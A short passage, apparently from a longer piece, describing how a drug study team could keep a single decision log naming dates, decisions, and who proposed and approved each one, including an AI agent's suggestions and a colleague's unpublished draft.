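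The drug study's team could keep such a record in one file. Each entry would give the date, the decision, who proposed it and who approved it. If the agent suggested comparing the drug with a rival treatment and the researcher agreed, the entry would name both. If the idea came from a colleague's unpublished draft that the researcher had pasted into the conversation, the entry would name the colleague too, so the team would know whom to ask before submitting the paper.
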